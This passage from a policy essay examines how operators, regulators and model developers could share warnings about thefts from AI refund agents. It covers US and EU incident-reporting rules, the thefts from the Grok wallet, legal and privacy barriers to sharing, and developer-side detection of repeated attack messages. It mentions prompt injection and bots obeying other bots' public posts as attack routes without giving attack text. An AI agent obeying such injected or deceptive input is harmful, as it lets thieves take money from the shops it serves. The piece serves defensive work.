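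An information-sharing centre for AI could pass warnings across those boundaries. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said talks were continuing but gave no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not appear to have opened the centre since. A private body in Florida launched in October 2025 under the same name as the planned centre, AI-ISAC, as announced in EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

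Such a centre could use the playbook that CISA (2025) published in January 2025 for voluntarily sharing information about AI threats among companies, American agencies and foreign partners. But CISA's role is now uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the White House's new AI task force have left CISA out, and that experts think the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without the agency.

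### What reporting rules leave out

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told AI developers in October 2026 to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter and find the root cause before restarting a system. It also provides ways to share near-misses, which could reveal a weakness before it causes a loss.

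This guidance would be a good model for refund agents, but it mostly concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Direction by an attacker, for example through a prompt injection, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident, so most thefts from agents would fall outside the definition. The task force's work is broader and includes hacks and jailbreaks, but the task force had not announced a finished reporting process by mid-November.

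As written, the EU's rules come closer to an early warning system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting incidents with high-risk systems. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a company has 15 days to report most serious incidents after learning of them, 10 if someone may have died, and two for certain others, including widespread infringements.

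Like the logging duties, this one can have little effect before December 2027 and would probably never apply to an ordinary refund agent. Even if it did, the Act limits "serious incidents" to harms such as death, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. If a thief takes $45 from each of twelve companies, each loss is far below that threshold. A rule based on the size of single losses will miss most near repeats, however much the thief takes in total.

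In industries that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, the draft guidance would limit reports under the AI Act to violations of fundamental rights. Other incidents would be reported under the industry's own rules. A regulator looking for links between thefts from agents in different industries would then need access to several sets of reports.

Reports under the Act also go to authorities, not to other operators. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive reports from companies under its exclusive supervision, such as those that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. The EU's July 2026 amendment requires the Office to pass the relevant information promptly to a national authority, but this provision doesn't require anyone to alert shops with similar agents.

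Even a perfect relay might be too slow. If the first of the 12 shops discovered its loss after three days, took the full 15 days to report it, and the others needed two more days to repair their agents, the warning would prevent fewer than four of the remaining 11 thefts.

### The Grok thefts as a test

Incident databases don't always connect repeat thefts from the same target. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the theft from Grok's wallet on 4 May 2026, but its list of similar incidents doesn't include the March 2025 theft from the same wallet. The list, which a program selects by comparing texts, does include a 2016 theft from a crypto fund called The DAO, a computer game with unbalanced AI opponents, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

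The database's editors could link such events by grouping a later incident under an earlier one as a "variant" if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This would help readers find repeats, but anyone who counted only the main entries could miss them. Editors would need to date each variant separately for the records to be useful in measuring repeat rates.

The OECD monitor classed the March 2025 token launches as a hazard because it relied on articles from 11 to 13 March, which evidently did not mention the theft a few days earlier. The monitor classed the May 2026 theft as an incident. Neither entry links to the other, so someone who read only the later one would not learn that the wallet had lost money before.

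The software could be improved to match the names Grok and Bankr, but it still could not have recorded the March theft from articles that left it out. A confidential report from Bankr could have recorded it. Bankr already knew of the danger, but other companies may have built bots that obey another bot's public posts. After March 2025, one sentence describing that design and its danger, with none of the attacker's text, would have been enough for those companies to check their own bots.

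The 19 May losses came 15 days after the DRB theft. If the EU's usual deadline had applied, Bankr could have reported the DRB theft on 19 May and still been on time.

### Objections to sharing

Security staff worry, with good reason, that attackers will learn from warnings. A dishonest shop owner could join a sharing scheme to collect working attacks, and thieves could learn even from a description of a repair which weakness to look for in agents that haven't been repaired. Software companies face the same problem and usually keep a flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it, often 90 days. Waiting that long would be much too slow to stop a thief who robs 12 shops in a month.

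A warning that prevents 8.8 thefts, but would cause 40 new ones if it leaked, prevents more thefts than it causes on average as long as the chance of a leak is below 8.8/40, or 22%. Leaving the attack text out of the warning lowers both the chance of a leak and the damage from one. Where thieves can already read the method in a public post, as they could with Grok, keeping it from other operators helps only the thieves.

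Companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew, facts that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. Receiving a warning carries a legal risk too, because a shop that ignores one can no longer say it didn't know. The sender also gains little. If an employee spends an hour, worth $40, on a warning that prevents 8.8 thefts of $45 each, the sender bears the $40 cost while other shops save $396.

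A 2015 US law authorises companies to share signs of cyber threats with each other and with the government, and protects specified kinds of sharing from liability (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and others want the protection extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The law probably covers prompt injection, which attacks a computer system, but it may not cover a lie about a missing parcel, which may count only as ordinary fraud.

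Infrastructure companies have already lost another legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security's previous council for these companies shielded them when they discussed incidents in meetings, but the founding document of its new council, ANCHOR-CI, omits this shield, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. On 12 November, the AI task force discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule. The European Commission offers a more modest reassurance, stating in its reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

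Privacy and competition law limit what operators can exchange. A card number that a shop has converted to a code can still be personal data, and shops can match their codes only if they use the same secret key, which makes a leak of that key more damaging. The matching is better left to a card company, which already has the numbers. Competitors also shouldn't use a warning scheme to agree on refund policies or on which customers to refuse. They rarely need to discuss either to describe an attack, and each shop can decide for itself how to respond.

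The danger to innocent people is the strongest reason to limit what operators share. A shop that wrongly suspects a customer can delay that person's refunds, and if it adds the customer to a shared list, other shops may delay them too. If 500 shops each add one innocent customer a month and keep entries for a year, the list will contain 6,000 innocent people, any of whom may face delays at all 500 shops. They may never find out which shop made the mistake.

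Operators should mostly share attack methods rather than details of suspects. A recipient can test a warning about a method, so a false one wastes only the effort of testing it, but the recipient has no similar way to test an accusation against a stranger. If operators do share details of suspects, the shared list needs at least the same safeguards as a single shop's list. A thief can escape such a list by using a new card, but an honest customer listed by mistake could stay flagged for years because they keep the same card.

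### What model developers can see

The developer of a model may be able to see all 12 thefts without asking anyone to share a record. Suppose the thief sends the same long, odd message once to each of 40 shops, and each shop has 25,000 conversations a month. The developer sees the message 40 times in a million conversations. That is the same rate each shop sees, but the repetition is suspicious because honest customers of different shops almost never write the same long message. A program that looks for near-copies across shops could find it on the first day, before any shop has noticed a loss.

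The developer can also act for everyone at once by adding the attack to a filter or to the training of the next model, which an operator can't do for other shops. The developer knows which customers received the message, so it can warn them directly without a list of who uses which model.

But the developer sees only the conversations, so the shop has to find out whether a parcel arrived. The developer also can't search conversations it has agreed not to store, and if anyone can download its model, it can't see the agents that run on other people's computers. It also loses track of a thief who switches to shops that use another company's model.

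Shops and developers could therefore divide the work. The shop would confirm the theft and send the developer the conversation. The developer would search for the same method in other deployments, tell their operators, and send the method to other developers, leaving out the customer's details. This would remove much of the delay, because other shops would hear of the theft before discovering their own losses. It would also make a small scheme more useful, since one report could protect every shop using the same model, including those that had never heard of the scheme.

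Operators would have to let the developer search their customers' conversations, and many have good reasons to refuse. A developer may also hesitate to tell operators about a weakness in its model, particularly if a competitor's model has the same weakness and the competitor keeps quiet. A duty to warn affected operators would put all developers in the same position. EU law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but not to the shops that use those models.

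The closest American arrangement is a group the government set up in July 2026, in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws they have discovered. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models and is also meant to prevent duplicated work. Members could use the same contacts to share reports of attacks on agents, but the group's stated purpose is to fix software flaws found by AI systems, so a shop whose agent has just been deceived would still have to find and warn the other 39 shops itself.
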